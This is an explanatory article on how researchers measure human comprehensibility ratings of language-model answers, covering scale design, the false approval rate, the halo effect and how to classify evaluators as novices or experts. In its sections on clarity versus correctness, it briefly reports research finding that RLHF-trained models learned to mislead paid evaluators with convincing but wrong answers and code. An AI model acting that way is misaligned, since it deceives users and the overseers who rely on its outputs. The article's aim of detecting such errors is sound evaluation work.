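# Human comprehensibility ratings of language-model answers

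## What a comprehensibility rating is and what it leaves out

A comprehensibility rating is a person's report of how easy a text was to understand. Researchers use these ratings to judge answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They show people an answer and ask them to rate how clear it is, most often from 1 to 5. The practice is common in medicine, where patients increasingly take their questions to chatbots, and is also used in research on dialogue, summaries and software. The evaluators may be members of the public, students or specialists. Some studies group them as novices, intermediates and experts based on their knowledge of the subject of the answers, not their experience with AI.

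*Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* (Maida, Mori and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly typical study. Ten Italians aged 50 to 69 each wrote one question for each of four situations, such as having just received a positive stool test result. The researchers put the 40 questions to ChatGPT-4o, and five senior specialists scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.1 for accuracy, 4.2 for completeness and 4.3 for comprehensibility. The ten patients also rated the answers, with a yes or no, and found them understandable in 95% of cases and trustworthy in 100%.

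Nobody tested what the patients had understood. The 4.3 is the opinion of five specialists about text meant for patients. If the patients themselves trusted every answer but found only 95% understandable, then in one case out of twenty they trusted an answer they did not find understandable.

### The Likert item

The 1-to-5 question is a Likert item, a statement or question that people answer on a short ordered scale, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It is named after the social psychologist Rensis Likert, who used "scale" only for the combined score over a set of items, usually eight or more. Most papers on language models call a single five-point question a Likert scale, which obscures a weakness of using only one item. Quirks in its wording directly affect the result, whereas they tend to average out over eight items.

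Questions about comprehensibility vary a good deal in wording and scale. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients rated the statement "The text is understandable" on a seven-point scale from no to yes. Other researchers use a three-point scale, or ask about "clarity" or "readability" instead.

### Four quantities that studies merge

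A comprehensibility rating is one of four things that a reader of these studies may want to know, and papers often use it in place of the other three.

Tested comprehension is what a reader can show they understood by answering questions about the content, recalling it, explaining it or applying it. Maida and colleagues could have measured it by asking each patient, after reading, what a positive stool test does and does not mean, and marking the replies. Persuasiveness is how far an answer leads a reader to accept its conclusion, whether or not it is true. The patients' "trustworthy" votes come closest to measuring this. Correctness is whether the answer's claims are true. Researchers judge it against an answer key (a reference judgment of which answers, or which claims in them, are correct), with a formal check such as running a program, or through careful expert review. The specialists'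 4.1 for accuracy is a rough form of expert review, since an overall impression scored from 1 to 5 is much less thorough than checking an answer claim by claim.

These quantities can change independently, even within one small study. When the patients asked how to get started with screening, the specialists' accuracy score fell to 3.7, but their comprehensibility score stayed above 4 in all four situations, and the patients still trusted all the answers. The radiation-imaging questionnaire could show such a gap because it has a separate item for "I trust the information presented in the text". However, it relies on patients' self-reports and doesn't test their comprehension.

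People confuse clarity and correctness more than any other pair of qualities, but an answer can be clear, correct, both or neither, and there are real examples of each. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is a good source of wrong answers. Paid evaluators judged a model's computer programs and its answers about long passages, while the researchers had an answer key. Radiologists' reports are a familiar example of text that is correct but unclear. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, 21 laypeople gave the original reports an average of 1.5 for understandability, compared with 4.4 for versions simplified by GPT-4o.

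| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | The explanation that Maida and colleagues quote: colon cancer screening means tests for people who have no symptoms | A consistent but untrue argument for the wrong answer about a passage, a pattern that Wen and colleagues describe |
| **Unclear** | A radiologist's original report, as the lay readers in *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* saw it | A hard-to-read program that fails some of its tests, a risk in the code that Wen and colleagues studied |

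A clarity rating separates clear answers from unclear ones but doesn't measure whether they are correct. A set of answers with an average rating of 4.3 could therefore be all true or mostly false. Nothing in the style of a clear wrong answer warns the reader, and a team that picks answers by clarity will discard unclear answers that are right.

The row also depends on who is reading. The radiology report is presumably plain enough to the physician who ordered the scan, so the same text can sit in the top row for one reader and the bottom row for another, while its column stays the same. A clarity score therefore means little without knowing who gave it. Lay ratings also need not match expert ones. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants' ratings of how confidently and easily they could follow advice did not differ significantly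 between answers that experts judged perfect and answers they judged imperfect.

### The false approval rate

To find out how often evaluators fall for wrong answers, a researcher has to ask them whether an answer is right and then compare their verdicts with a key. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right:

false approval rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

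Papers often call it the false positive rate, as Wen and colleagues do. Their evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the evaluators accept 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. They have approved 88% of the answers, but their false approval rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. This is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 12 out of 88, or about 14%. That second figure depends heavily on how good the model is, and will be tiny for a model that is nearly always right, even if the evaluators catch almost no errors. The false approval rate is therefore the better guide to whether people can spot a mistake. But an evaluator who rejects everything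 has a false approval rate of zero, so a study should also report the share of right answers that evaluators rejected, here 4 out of 80.

This number can't be calculated from clarity ratings, because a reader who gives an answer 5 for clarity has not approved it. A researcher who counts every 4 or 5 as acceptance is calculating something else under the same name. The calculation also requires an answer key. For the passage questions, three to five people working without a time limit had settled the correct choices in advance. For the programs, the key was a set of automatic tests, 34 per problem on average. A reply to a worried parent about a child's pneumonia has no such key.

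### Why researchers use ratings anyway

The method exists mainly because these answers have no key. A multiple-choice answer can be checked against the correct option, but two good explanations of the same disease may share hardly a sentence. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, point out that older automatic scores, which count the words an answer shares with one reference text, penalise valid paraphrases. Longer texts often have no reference answer. A person can judge an answer without one, and asking about clarity removes the need for a key completely, because no reply to "how easy was this to understand?" can be marked wrong.

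Readers are also the people the answers are for. If a patient says that a paragraph about colonoscopy lost them halfway, that is evidence about the paragraph that no benchmark score would have supplied. I don't think this argument for the method is weak, but the sources don't allow it to stand alone. It holds only when the raters are the people the answers are meant for, and in many studies they are not.

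Cost is also a factor. Wen and colleagues describe untimed expert judgment as too expensive for training or evaluating models on a large scale. They paid the freelancers who judged the passage answers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, with a limit of three minutes each. Clarity ratings can cost even less, partly because no one has to check the answers. Raters need no reference material, and researchers don't have to work out who was right.

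### How common the method is

The best count of how often health care studies rate comprehensibility comes from Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*. They reviewed 71 studies in which people judged a model's answers, classing 45 as public-health studies, mostly about information for patients and the public, and 26 as clinical studies, about support for doctors' work. Evaluators rated understandability in 20 of the public-health studies (44%) and 7 of the clinical ones (27%). Accuracy was the most frequent criterion in both groups, so a clarity score usually comes with some judgment of accuracy. When the same few people gave both ratings, readers may wrongly treat each as confirming the other.

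Rating panels were usually small, with five or fewer members in 47 of the 71 studies and only one or two in 22 of those. The most common length for a Likert item was five points, which 24 studies used. No other length appeared in more than six. Many of the remaining studies relied on scoring guides that the researchers had written themselves.

Definitions varied more than the scales did. Yang, Ko and Woo found that "usefulness" meant relevance in one study, completeness in another and clarity in a third, and that five studies did not define what they rated. Some of the original researchers also reported that their evaluators interpreted the same criterion differently or struggled to tell neighbouring scores apart. A 4.2 from one paper and a 4.5 from another may therefore not measure the same thing.

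The reviewers define a text as understandable if it is clear to "the intended audience". But matching their list of studies that rated understandability against their list of panels shows that only clinicians did the rating in 20 of the 27 studies. Five had mixed panels of clinicians and others, and two did not specify the panel clearly. None used a panel made up only of lay readers. A clinician who scores an answer on a patient's behalf is predicting someone else's comprehension, so the score is not a comprehensibility rating in the strict sense of a reader's own report.

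Such forecasts may be too generous. In *Large language models and child mortality*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four paediatricians score 100 answers to common public queries about childhood illness, and the median comprehensibility score was 4 out of 5. A standard readability formula put the same answers at about a twelfth-grade level, the end of American high school, while health-education guidelines typically recommend staying below eighth grade. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so a text full of words like "pneumonia" and "antibiotics" will score as hard even if parents follow it easily. The gap is a reason to ask some parents, though it does not prove the paediatricians wrong.

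The review covers papers up to July 2025, and 70 of its 71 studies tested ChatGPT, so the models in it are old, but researchers still use the same design with newer ones. In *Quality of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Common Patient Questions About Peripheral Nerve Stimulation*, Odonkor, Siddique and colleagues (2026) put 21 questions about a treatment for nerve pain to ChatGPT-5.0 and had 15 physicians and a nurse educator rate the answers. Comprehensibility averaged 2.8 on a three-point scale. The panel included no patients, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. They also warn against taking readability as a sign of correctness, and their results support this. One answer about care after the procedure scored 2.9 for comprehensibility, near the top, but 2.4 for accuracy, tied for the lowest.

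Studies outside medicine also use small panels and criteria that researchers devise themselves. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 language-technology papers in which people evaluated longer texts. Likert scales appeared in 22% of the papers and other numeric scales in 21%. The median number of evaluators was three, and only about half the papers justified their choice of what to rate. Comparisons between novices and experts can also involve very few people. In *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), four novices and four experts rated how interpretable and well explained a system's predictions were.

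More recently, researchers have begun using other language models to do the rating. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found that the share of text-generation papers using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share using AI judges rose from almost zero to 46%. Human ratings are still needed to check the AI judges, but only 16% of the 2025 papers reported such a check. Where researchers compared the two, AI and human scores agreed moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower on fluency and coherence, the criteria closest to clarity.

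## Writing the questions and presenting the answers

A clarity score depends on the wording of the question and on how the researchers show the answer. Getting both right takes little effort before a survey starts, but mistakes are very hard to fix once the ratings are in.

### Defining comprehensibility for the rater

Researchers often leave raters to guess what a criterion means. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which develops a scoring guide for explanations, found that people who judged the "fluency" of machine translations almost never received a proper definition of the word. At Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, took more care. They divided comprehensibility into four parts and defined each for the raters:

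- Readability is the ease with which a person can read the text, which depends on its style and how well it engages readers.
- Fluency is a smooth, logical flow with well-formed grammar.
- Understandability is how easily the reader can grasp the meaning, which depends on the reader as well as the text.
- Non-redundancy is the absence of unnecessary repetition.

Twenty people then rated eight texts in which four language models explained why the institute runs listening tests. In interviews afterwards, participants complained that the criteria overlapped. They struggled to tell readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability.

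Understandability and readability scores can differ in extreme cases. When one model produced nothing but the letters A to E, five people rated the text on a scale of 1 to 5, and it averaged 1.0 for understandability but 2.6 for readability. The letters were easy to read but meant nothing. A survey with room for only one item should therefore measure how well readers grasp the meaning. *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a project on translating medical speech, has a usable short definition: how easily a reader can understand the translated text without referring to the source. Fluency and repetition may explain a poor score, but they are worth separate items only if the researchers want to know what to fix.

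The same raters also scored "honesty", and 45% had difficulty with it, partly because they felt they needed to know the author's intentions. "Correct" is a better word than "honest" to use in a survey.

Definitions also have to be easy to find. *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, a companion study by Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, describes how the Fraunhofer survey hid its definitions behind a small icon. Most participants struggled to find them, and clicking the icon instead of hovering over it sent people back to the top of the page. The researchers then added an introductory page and click-to-expand definitions, but two of five new participants still had trouble finding the expandable text. Printing a one-sentence definition under the item avoids this problem.

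### One quantity per item

With an item such as "The answer is clear and accurate", a rater has no good way to score an answer that is clear but wrong. Many will choose a 3, which looks the same in the data as a 3 for an answer that is mediocre in both respects.

A single-word criterion can have the same fault. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) defines "quality" in its instructions as how human-like, fluent and coherent a text seems, but a text can be fluent and coherent yet obviously machine-written. In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi (2024) had an expert and a novice score a chatbot's answers about education reports. Their description of "clarity" covers whether the question calls for a certain format and whether the response is brief or verbose, but not whether anyone understood it. The two evaluators agreed more on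 clarity than on any other criterion. Their agreement coefficient, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.52 for clarity and 0.12 for correctness. This may be because length and format are easy to see, so high agreement doesn't prove that an item measures what its name suggests.

The remedy is to use a separate item for each quantity and tell raters what to ignore. *LingGen* (2024), for instance, instructs raters to disregard factual correctness when they judge fluency. Each item should also be about the rater's own reading, as in "The answer was easy for me to understand." If the item is "The text is understandable," a doctor might guess how well patients would understand it.

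If there is time, two items per quantity are better than one. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), raters saw both "The question is clear" and an opposite statement that the question is ambiguous. Anyone who agrees with both is probably either not reading carefully or inclined to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

### Choosing the scale

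A five-point scale is a sensible default. Abeysinghe and Circi cite a recommendation of five or seven points, and raters can find fewer options too limiting. When Popp and colleagues gave five people only "yes", "no" and "I don't know", two asked for options such as "partly true". A three-point scale also makes a ceiling effect more likely, because satisfied raters can only give the top score.

The wording of the anchors, the labels on a scale's points, matters as much as the number of points. *LingGen* describes each score in words and illustrates it with a sentence. A 4, for example, means minor imperfections that barely affect reading. Abeysinghe and Circi gave sample answers for 1, 3 and 5 and left the evaluators to interpret 2 and 4. Examples help when raters are judging a property of the text. They are riskier when readers are reporting their own experience, because an example of a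 "clear" answer shows them what the researchers find clear. For a comprehensibility rating, a verbal label on each of the five points is enough.

Mertsiotaki and colleagues made that change when they redesigned the Fraunhofer survey. Five new raters chose the middle point 33 times in 400 ratings, down from 59 in the original version. But the researchers also rewrote the instructions, moved the definitions and kept the text in view as people scrolled, so it is impossible to say how much the labels contributed.

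The midpoint of a rating scale should never also mean "I don't know". In *Play Favorites* (2025), the midpoint of a completeness item means either that about half the necessary information is present or that the right amount is unclear. A rater who knows an answer is half complete therefore gives the same score as one who can't tell how complete it is. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues warn in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that this kind of uncertainty affects the reliability of Likert scores.

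A separate "cannot judge" option solves this. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), for example, uses arguments that experts rated as low, medium, high or "not assessable". People choose such options when they have them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated chatbot responses. In conversations with no set topic, participants answered "N/A" 21% of the time when asked whether a response reflected their values. A forced scale would have turned those answers into numbers with little meaning.

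A "cannot judge" option matters less for clarity than for correctness, because readers can nearly always say whether they found a text easy. Researchers should report how often people chose it. If a layperson ticks it for half the answers, that helps show how checkable those answers are.

### Scoring answers or comparing them

Raters can score answers one at a time, or they can compare two and pick the clearer one. Popp and colleagues tried four formats on the same texts, with five people in each group: scores from 1 to 5, yes-or-no judgments, a choice between two texts, and a choice of the best and worst of four. Scoring took 26 minutes on average, while pairwise comparison took 61 because *n* texts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and 20 would make 190. Three of the five people who compared pairs found it tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed.

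The researchers estimated that a properly sized study of eight texts would need 13 raters and €69 if raters scored the texts, but 187 raters and €2,297 if they compared pairs. These estimates come from groups of five and are too rough to budget with, though it is believable that scoring needs fewer raters and is cheaper.

The format may also affect the result. GPT-4 had the highest comprehensibility total in all four groups, but Luminous-Base, a much weaker model, came second in three groups and last in the fourth, where people picked the best and worst of four answers. Each group had five different people, so this difference could be due to chance.

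Comparisons also don't show how comprehensible either text is, because evaluators must pick one even if both are incomprehensible. A general question about preference doesn't reveal the reasons for the choice either. Evaluators preferred answers from Abeysinghe and Circi's chatbot to human-written ones 47% of the time, but the researchers couldn't tell from that figure what to improve. Scores suit a study of whether patients can follow a chatbot's answers. Comparisons are more useful for detecting small differences between two versions of the same answer, as long as the question is "Which was easier for you to understand?" rather than "Which do you prefer?"

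### Home-made items and validated instruments

Researchers wrote most of the items above for a single study, usually without testing them first. Health researchers can also use well-known instruments such as PEMAT and DISCERN, which their developers tested on real leaflets, but neither measures the same thing as a clarity item written for one study.

PEMAT, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, comes from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, or AHRQ. The version for printable texts has 17 items on understandability and seven on actionability, meaning whether readers can tell what to do. A rater agrees or disagrees that the text has a given feature, such as everyday language, a logical sequence or a summary. The score is the percentage of applicable items that the text meets:

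understandability = items rated "agree" ÷ (items rated "agree" + items rated "disagree") × 100

A leaflet with 12 agreements, three disagreements and one item that doesn't apply scores 12 out of 15, or 80%.

DISCERN, from the University of Oxford and the British Library, is a questionnaire for rating written information about treatment choices. *The DISCERN Questionnaire* has 15 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, followed by an overall rating. Eight questions cover reliability, including whether the publication makes its sources, dates and uncertainties clear. The other seven cover the treatments, including their benefits, their risks and what happens without them.

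| | Home-made clarity item | PEMAT (print version) | DISCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it scores** | The reader's own ease of understanding | Features that should help people understand and act | Whether treatment information is well sourced, balanced and complete |
| **Intended rater** | Ideally, the intended reader | Health professionals, librarians and others who provide materials | Anyone |
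| **Scale** | Usually 1 to 5 | Agree or disagree, turned into a percentage | 1 to 5 |
| **What it leaves out** | Correctness, and proof that the reader understood | Accuracy and comprehensiveness | Accuracy of the evidence, readability and layout |

A wrong answer can score high on either instrument. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* warns of this, and the University of Oxford's *DISCERN* page explains that checking the evidence would require other sources. This matters for chatbots, which can invent references. An answer that lists fictitious studies could score well on DISCERN's question about sources, since raters are not supposed to need other publications, while a correct two-sentence reply with no references would score badly.

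PEMAT is also poorly suited to short answers. For a text of two paragraphs with no numbers, tables or pictures, eight of the 17 understandability items don't apply. A single "disagree" rating on one of the remaining nine lowers the score by 11 percentage points. One of those nine is whether the text uses visual aids wherever they would help, which a plain-text chatbot may be unable to do.

Researchers also can't use only the DISCERN questions they like and still call the result DISCERN. The University of Oxford's *Instructions* say to use the tool as a whole, leaving out a question only when it doesn't suit the publication. For patient information, a good combination is to have a professional rate the text with PEMAT and patients answer a question about its clarity.

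### The halo effect

Readers can give almost the same score to every quality of an answer, even when the questions separate those qualities well. In the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, a rater's overall impression influences the rating of each quality. A reader who likes an answer may mark it as clear, complete and trustworthy without considering each quality separately.

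*XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents 24,204 explanations of why a language model chose a particular answer to a common-sense question. Fifty online participants rated a sample of 20 explanations on seven items, each with a three-point scale. Ratings of understandability and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.71, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers took this to suggest that clearer explanations increase trust.

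That may be true, but the correlation would look the same if trust came first, because people may find an explanation easier to follow when they already believe it. A halo effect could also raise both ratings. The quality of the model's choice could raise both too, and the study has evidence for this. Understandability averaged 0.91 out of 1 when the model had chosen correctly and 0.74 when it had chosen wrongly, while perceived accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.64. The explanations of wrong choices may have been harder to follow, or readers may have marked them down because they disagreed with the choice.

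The wording of the items is another possible cause. As printed in *XplainLLM*, the "disagree" option for trust has the same description as the one for understanding, that the explanation is "unclear or contains overly complex terms or convoluted sentences". If raters saw this text, they were told to distrust any unclear explanation, which created at least part of the correlation. This looks like a copying mistake that a pilot with a few people would probably catch.

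To find out whether clarity affects trust, researchers have to change only the clarity. They could write a plain and a convoluted version of the same explanation, assign them to readers at random, and compare the trust ratings. To test whether trust affects how clear readers find a text, they would keep the text fixed and change how much readers trust it, for example by changing the name of the supposed author.

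PRISM has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite response on seven qualities, including fluency, factuality and safety. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu averaged these ratings for each of 21 models, the mean correlation between qualities was 0.92. The better models may have been better on all seven qualities, or participants may have based all seven ratings on one general impression.

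AHRQ tells PEMAT raters not to let one item influence another, which is good advice but hard to follow. A more practical safeguard is to put the clarity item on its own page immediately after the answer, before any mention of trust or truth.

### Showing the answers

Raters shouldn't know whether a person or a particular model wrote an answer, because a label can affect how people receive the text. Shekar and colleagues tested this effect with medical answers. Even without a label, a phrase like "as an AI" gives the source away, and a characteristic layout can too. Researchers can delete such phrases and put every answer in the same typeface, then ask raters at the end to guess who wrote each one. If raters guess much better than chance, the sources weren't hidden well enough.

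Each rater should see the answers in a different random order. Half the texts in the Fraunhofer survey were bad outputs chosen on purpose, and an ordinary paragraph probably looks excellent to a rater who has just read a bad output, such as a list of five letters. Popp and colleagues shuffled the texts for this reason. They meant to shuffle the questions too, but a technical error prevented this in one group.

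The case for shuffling is less clear for questions. Abeysinghe and Circi warn that the order and framing of questions can change ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for an order effect in PRISM's opening survey and found that an item's position moved scores by at most 1.4 points out of 100, but those items were about what people want from AI in general, with no text to judge. Shuffling spreads order effects evenly, whereas a fixed order with clarity first keeps the later questions from affecting the clarity score. The fixed order seems better for a study mainly about clarity.

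Length is the hardest feature to handle. In PRISM, it was more strongly associated with overall ratings than any other feature Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated about 5.6 points higher out of 100. People also saw longer responses as more factual, which may be partly fair, since a longer response can hold more facts. But the responses were short, with a median of 57 words. In the Fraunhofer survey, some concise texts did better than GPT-4's wordier ones.

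Whether to match answer lengths depends on what the researchers want to know. If they are testing whether one style of wording is clearer, the versions should be about equally long. If they want to know which of two chatbots patients find clearer, trimming the answers would create texts that neither chatbot wrote, so it is better to leave the answers unedited and report their word counts alongside the ratings.

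A time limit changes what the rating means, because an answer that is clear after ten minutes of study may not be clear to someone skimming it on a phone. Any limit should therefore be close to the time readers would spend in practice. If there is no limit, the survey software can record how long each person spent, which also shows which raters clicked through in seconds.

Researchers also have to decide whether raters may look things up. Raters should not do so when judging clarity, because someone who has just read an encyclopedia article on colonoscopy is no longer judging the answer alone. They may reread the answer, and the page should keep it visible, as all five people who scored texts in the original Fraunhofer survey wanted. Looking things up does help raters judge correctness, and Abeysinghe and Circi let their evaluators consult the reports behind the chatbot's answers.

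Showing raters the source too early can confuse them about what to judge. The Fraunhofer raters saw the original passage, the question and the generated text on one page, and many were unsure whether to judge how well the text reproduced the passage or how well it answered the question. It is simpler to collect the clarity rating first, then reveal the sources and ask about correctness.

### A model questionnaire

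The questionnaire below covers comprehensibility, persuasiveness and correctness. Tested comprehension needs a separate test.

| Quantity | Bad version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensibility** | "The answer is clear and accurate." 1 = no, 5 = yes | "The answer was easy for me to understand." Strongly disagree / disagree / neither agree nor disagree / agree / strongly agree |
| **Persuasiveness** | "The answer is convincing and trustworthy." 1 = no, 5 = yes | "How likely is it that a positive stool test means a person has cancer?" 0 / 25 / 50 / 75 / 100% / I have no opinion |
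| **Judged correctness** | "Rate the correctness of the answer." 1 = wrong, 3 = partly correct or unsure, 5 = correct | "Is the answer right?" Right / wrong / I cannot judge. "If it is wrong, mark the first false statement." |

The clarity item comes straight after the answer, with no sources on the page. The persuasion item states the claim, here one about bowel cancer screening, without mentioning the answer's quality. Responses to it need a baseline, since a reader who gives 75% after reading the answer might have given 75% before. Asking the same people beforehand would provide one, but would also alert them to the answer's topic. With enough participants, it is better to ask a separate group who never see the answer.

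Raters answer the correctness question last, once they can open the sources. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters mark "right". Wrong answers marked "I cannot judge" stay in the total, because excluding them could give a group that recognised the limits of its knowledge a worse rate than one that guessed.

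## Choosing novice, intermediate and expert evaluators

A clarity score depends on who gives it, so researchers who sort evaluators into novices, intermediates and experts must have a sound method for doing so and know what each group can judge.

### Assigning people to a level

Researchers can ask people to rate their own knowledge, rely on credentials such as a degree or a job, or give a short test.

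Self-report is the quickest method of sorting evaluators by expertise. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, asked 251 people in the UK and the US to rate their knowledge of laptops from 1 to 7. The participants then used a chatbot that gave advice on buying one. The chatbot followed a script instead of using a language model, which let the researchers control exactly what people read. The researchers justified self-report with earlier findings that people's ratings of their own knowledge correlate with their tested knowledge. But a correlation across a group still leaves many individuals misclassified, and in a study by Guo and colleagues, self-declared experts scored worst on a quiz. Schott and colleagues list self-report as a limitation of their study and recommend adding an objective test, such as a quiz on laptop components.

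People also change their self-ratings as they read. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, had 40 students ask a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rate their expertise on each one. Some students raised their ratings as a topic became familiar, or lowered them after meeting a concept they didn't know. Evaluators should therefore rate their knowledge of each topic separately, before they see the first answer.

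Credentials are harder to exaggerate, but they usually cover too wide a field. The students in the *ExPerT* study came in roughly equal numbers from the three subjects, and each did one task in every subject. They called themselves proficient or expert for only 165 questions (13%), although a third of the tasks were in their own field. They may have asked more questions about the fields they didn't know, but the figure suggests that chemistry students don't feel like experts on every chemistry question.

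Programmers' expertise also depends on the topic. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another with many languages and tools. Someone who has written Python for ten years may be a novice on questions about database locks.

A narrower credential works better. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, invited only professors who had taught contract law from one particular casebook in the previous four years. Even these professors flagged 14 of the 153 answers they wrote to typical student questions, either because they didn't teach the subject or because they had needed to research it. Such a flag is worth copying because it lets researchers check whether the results change without the doubtful answers. In this study,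 excluding them hardly changed the results.

A knowledge test is the best way to sort evaluators into novices, intermediates and experts, because these labels refer to how much someone knows. The test should cover the knowledge that the answers take for granted, not what they explain. For example, before showing evaluators answers about bowel cancer screening, a researcher could ask what a polyp is. The researcher should leave the meaning of a positive stool test for the comprehension questions afterwards, because asking about it earlier would alert evaluators to points they are about to read.

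Suppose the test has eight questions with four options each. Someone who guesses every answer will get two right on average. About one guesser in nine will get four or more right, but only about one in 240 will get six or more. If intermediates are defined as people with four or five correct answers, that group will include some lucky novices, while an expert group that starts at six will include very few. An "I don't know" option reduces guessing. Eight questions probably won't separate a specialist from a well-read amateur, so it makes sense to require a credential from experts as well.

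Researchers who have only chat logs can't test users' expertise, so they must infer it from what the users typed. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, had GPT-4 Turbo sort users of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot into five levels of expertise. Three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand to check the results, but they found the five levels too hard to tell apart and used three instead. Their labels then matched the model's in at least 70% of cases.

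Wording can mislead about a person's expertise. In the *ExPerT* data, a student who claimed to be an expert typed "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling", along with a second technical term. A model given only the text classified the student as a novice.

### What a cut-off throws away

Dividing people into groups by knowledge discards the differences within each group. Schott and colleagues counted people who chose 1 to 4 as novices and those who chose 5 to 7 as experts. They set this cutoff in advance using an earlier survey of 135 similar people, whom it split almost evenly.

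In that earlier survey, 32 people chose 4 and 37 chose 5, so a one-point change in their answers could move about half the sample into the other group. The split puts someone who chose 4 in the same group as someone who chose 1, rather than with someone who chose 5. It also makes "expert" mean little more than "above average for an online panel".

Schott and colleagues acknowledge that such a split loses information and makes the statistics less efficient. If knowledge follows a bell curve and has a straight-line relationship with clarity ratings, splitting people at the median multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.24. A study that splits 100 people this way has roughly as much statistical power as one that uses the full scores of 64.

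Dividing people into three groups loses less information than dividing them into two, but researchers can avoid the loss entirely by recruiting by group and analysing by score. Quotas ensure that enough people take part at each level. Schott and colleagues, for instance, recruited at least 30 novices and 30 experts for each version of their chatbot. In the main analysis, researchers can then relate the clarity ratings to the full test scores. They can also report group averages, which some readers find easier to follow.

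### What each group can judge

Novices are the best judges of whether an answer is clear to novices. Experts can judge its content, but they can only guess what a beginner will find difficult.

In the laptop study, novices and experts had different concerns. When Schott and colleagues asked what else would have helped, 49% of novices and 15% of experts mentioned confusion about technical terms or what the parts did. Experts most often wanted more details, such as price or brand (36%, compared with 12% of novices). A company that consulted only experts might have added brand names and left "RAM" unexplained.

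Novices and experts also gave different ratings. Some versions of the chatbot added labels such as "mid-range" to the technical specifications to help novices interpret the numbers. Experts gave these labels an average of 4.04 out of 5 for helpfulness, but novices gave them only 2.97. Novices gave 3.88 to sentences explaining what each part does and 4.20 to labels and explanations together. The experts' averages for those two versions were 4.14 and 3.92. The experts' three averages were so close that their order could easily be due to chance, and a panel made up only of experts would not have shown that novices found labels alone less helpful.

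Participants also rated how accurate the advice was, with "I don't know" as an option. Of the 125 novices, 53 chose it (42%), compared with 13 of the 126 experts (10%). Among those who gave a score, novices averaged 3.83 and experts 3.94. These averages don't show the main difference, which is that far more novices felt unable to judge.

| Question | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
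| **Was it easy for you to understand?** | Authoritative for other novices | Authoritative for other intermediates | Authoritative only for other experts |
| **Would a beginner find it easy?** | Better to ask about the novice's own reading | A guess | A guess that researchers should check with novices |
| **Is it correct?** | Useful mainly for measuring how many errors novices miss | Useful mainly for measuring how many errors intermediates miss | The best available judgment if there is no answer key, given sources and enough time |

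Asking novices whether answers are correct is still worthwhile because it shows how often they accept wrong ones, which is important if novices will use the system. But their judgments are results of the study, so they can't be used to determine which answers are correct.

### The expertise reversal effect

Explanations that help beginners can hinder experts, as the psychologists Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller described in their 2003 paper *The Expertise Reversal Effect*. The idea rests on the limits of working memory, which can hold only a little new information at a time. Guidance saves beginners effort because they have no framework for a new subject, while experts have to reconcile it with the framework they already have. The research was about how well people learn from teaching materials, not how they rate them.

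If the effect carries over to clarity ratings, adding an explanation should raise novices' scores and lower experts' scores. For example, novices might rate a brief answer 2.5 and an expanded version 4.0, while experts rate them 4.5 and 3.5. A panel with equal numbers of each would then prefer the expanded version, by 3.75 to 3.5, but a panel with three experts for every novice would prefer the brief one, by 4.0 to 3.6. The mix of the panel can therefore determine which answer scores higher, and an overall average doesn't show that the two groups reacted strongly in opposite directions.

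To test for a reversal, researchers need to compare the two groups' changes:

difference in effect = (novices' expanded − novices' brief) − (experts' expanded − experts' brief)

In the invented example, the novices' change minus the experts' change is 1.5 − (−1.0), or 2.5 points. A positive result shows only that novices gained more than experts. For a reversal, the experts' scores must also fall.

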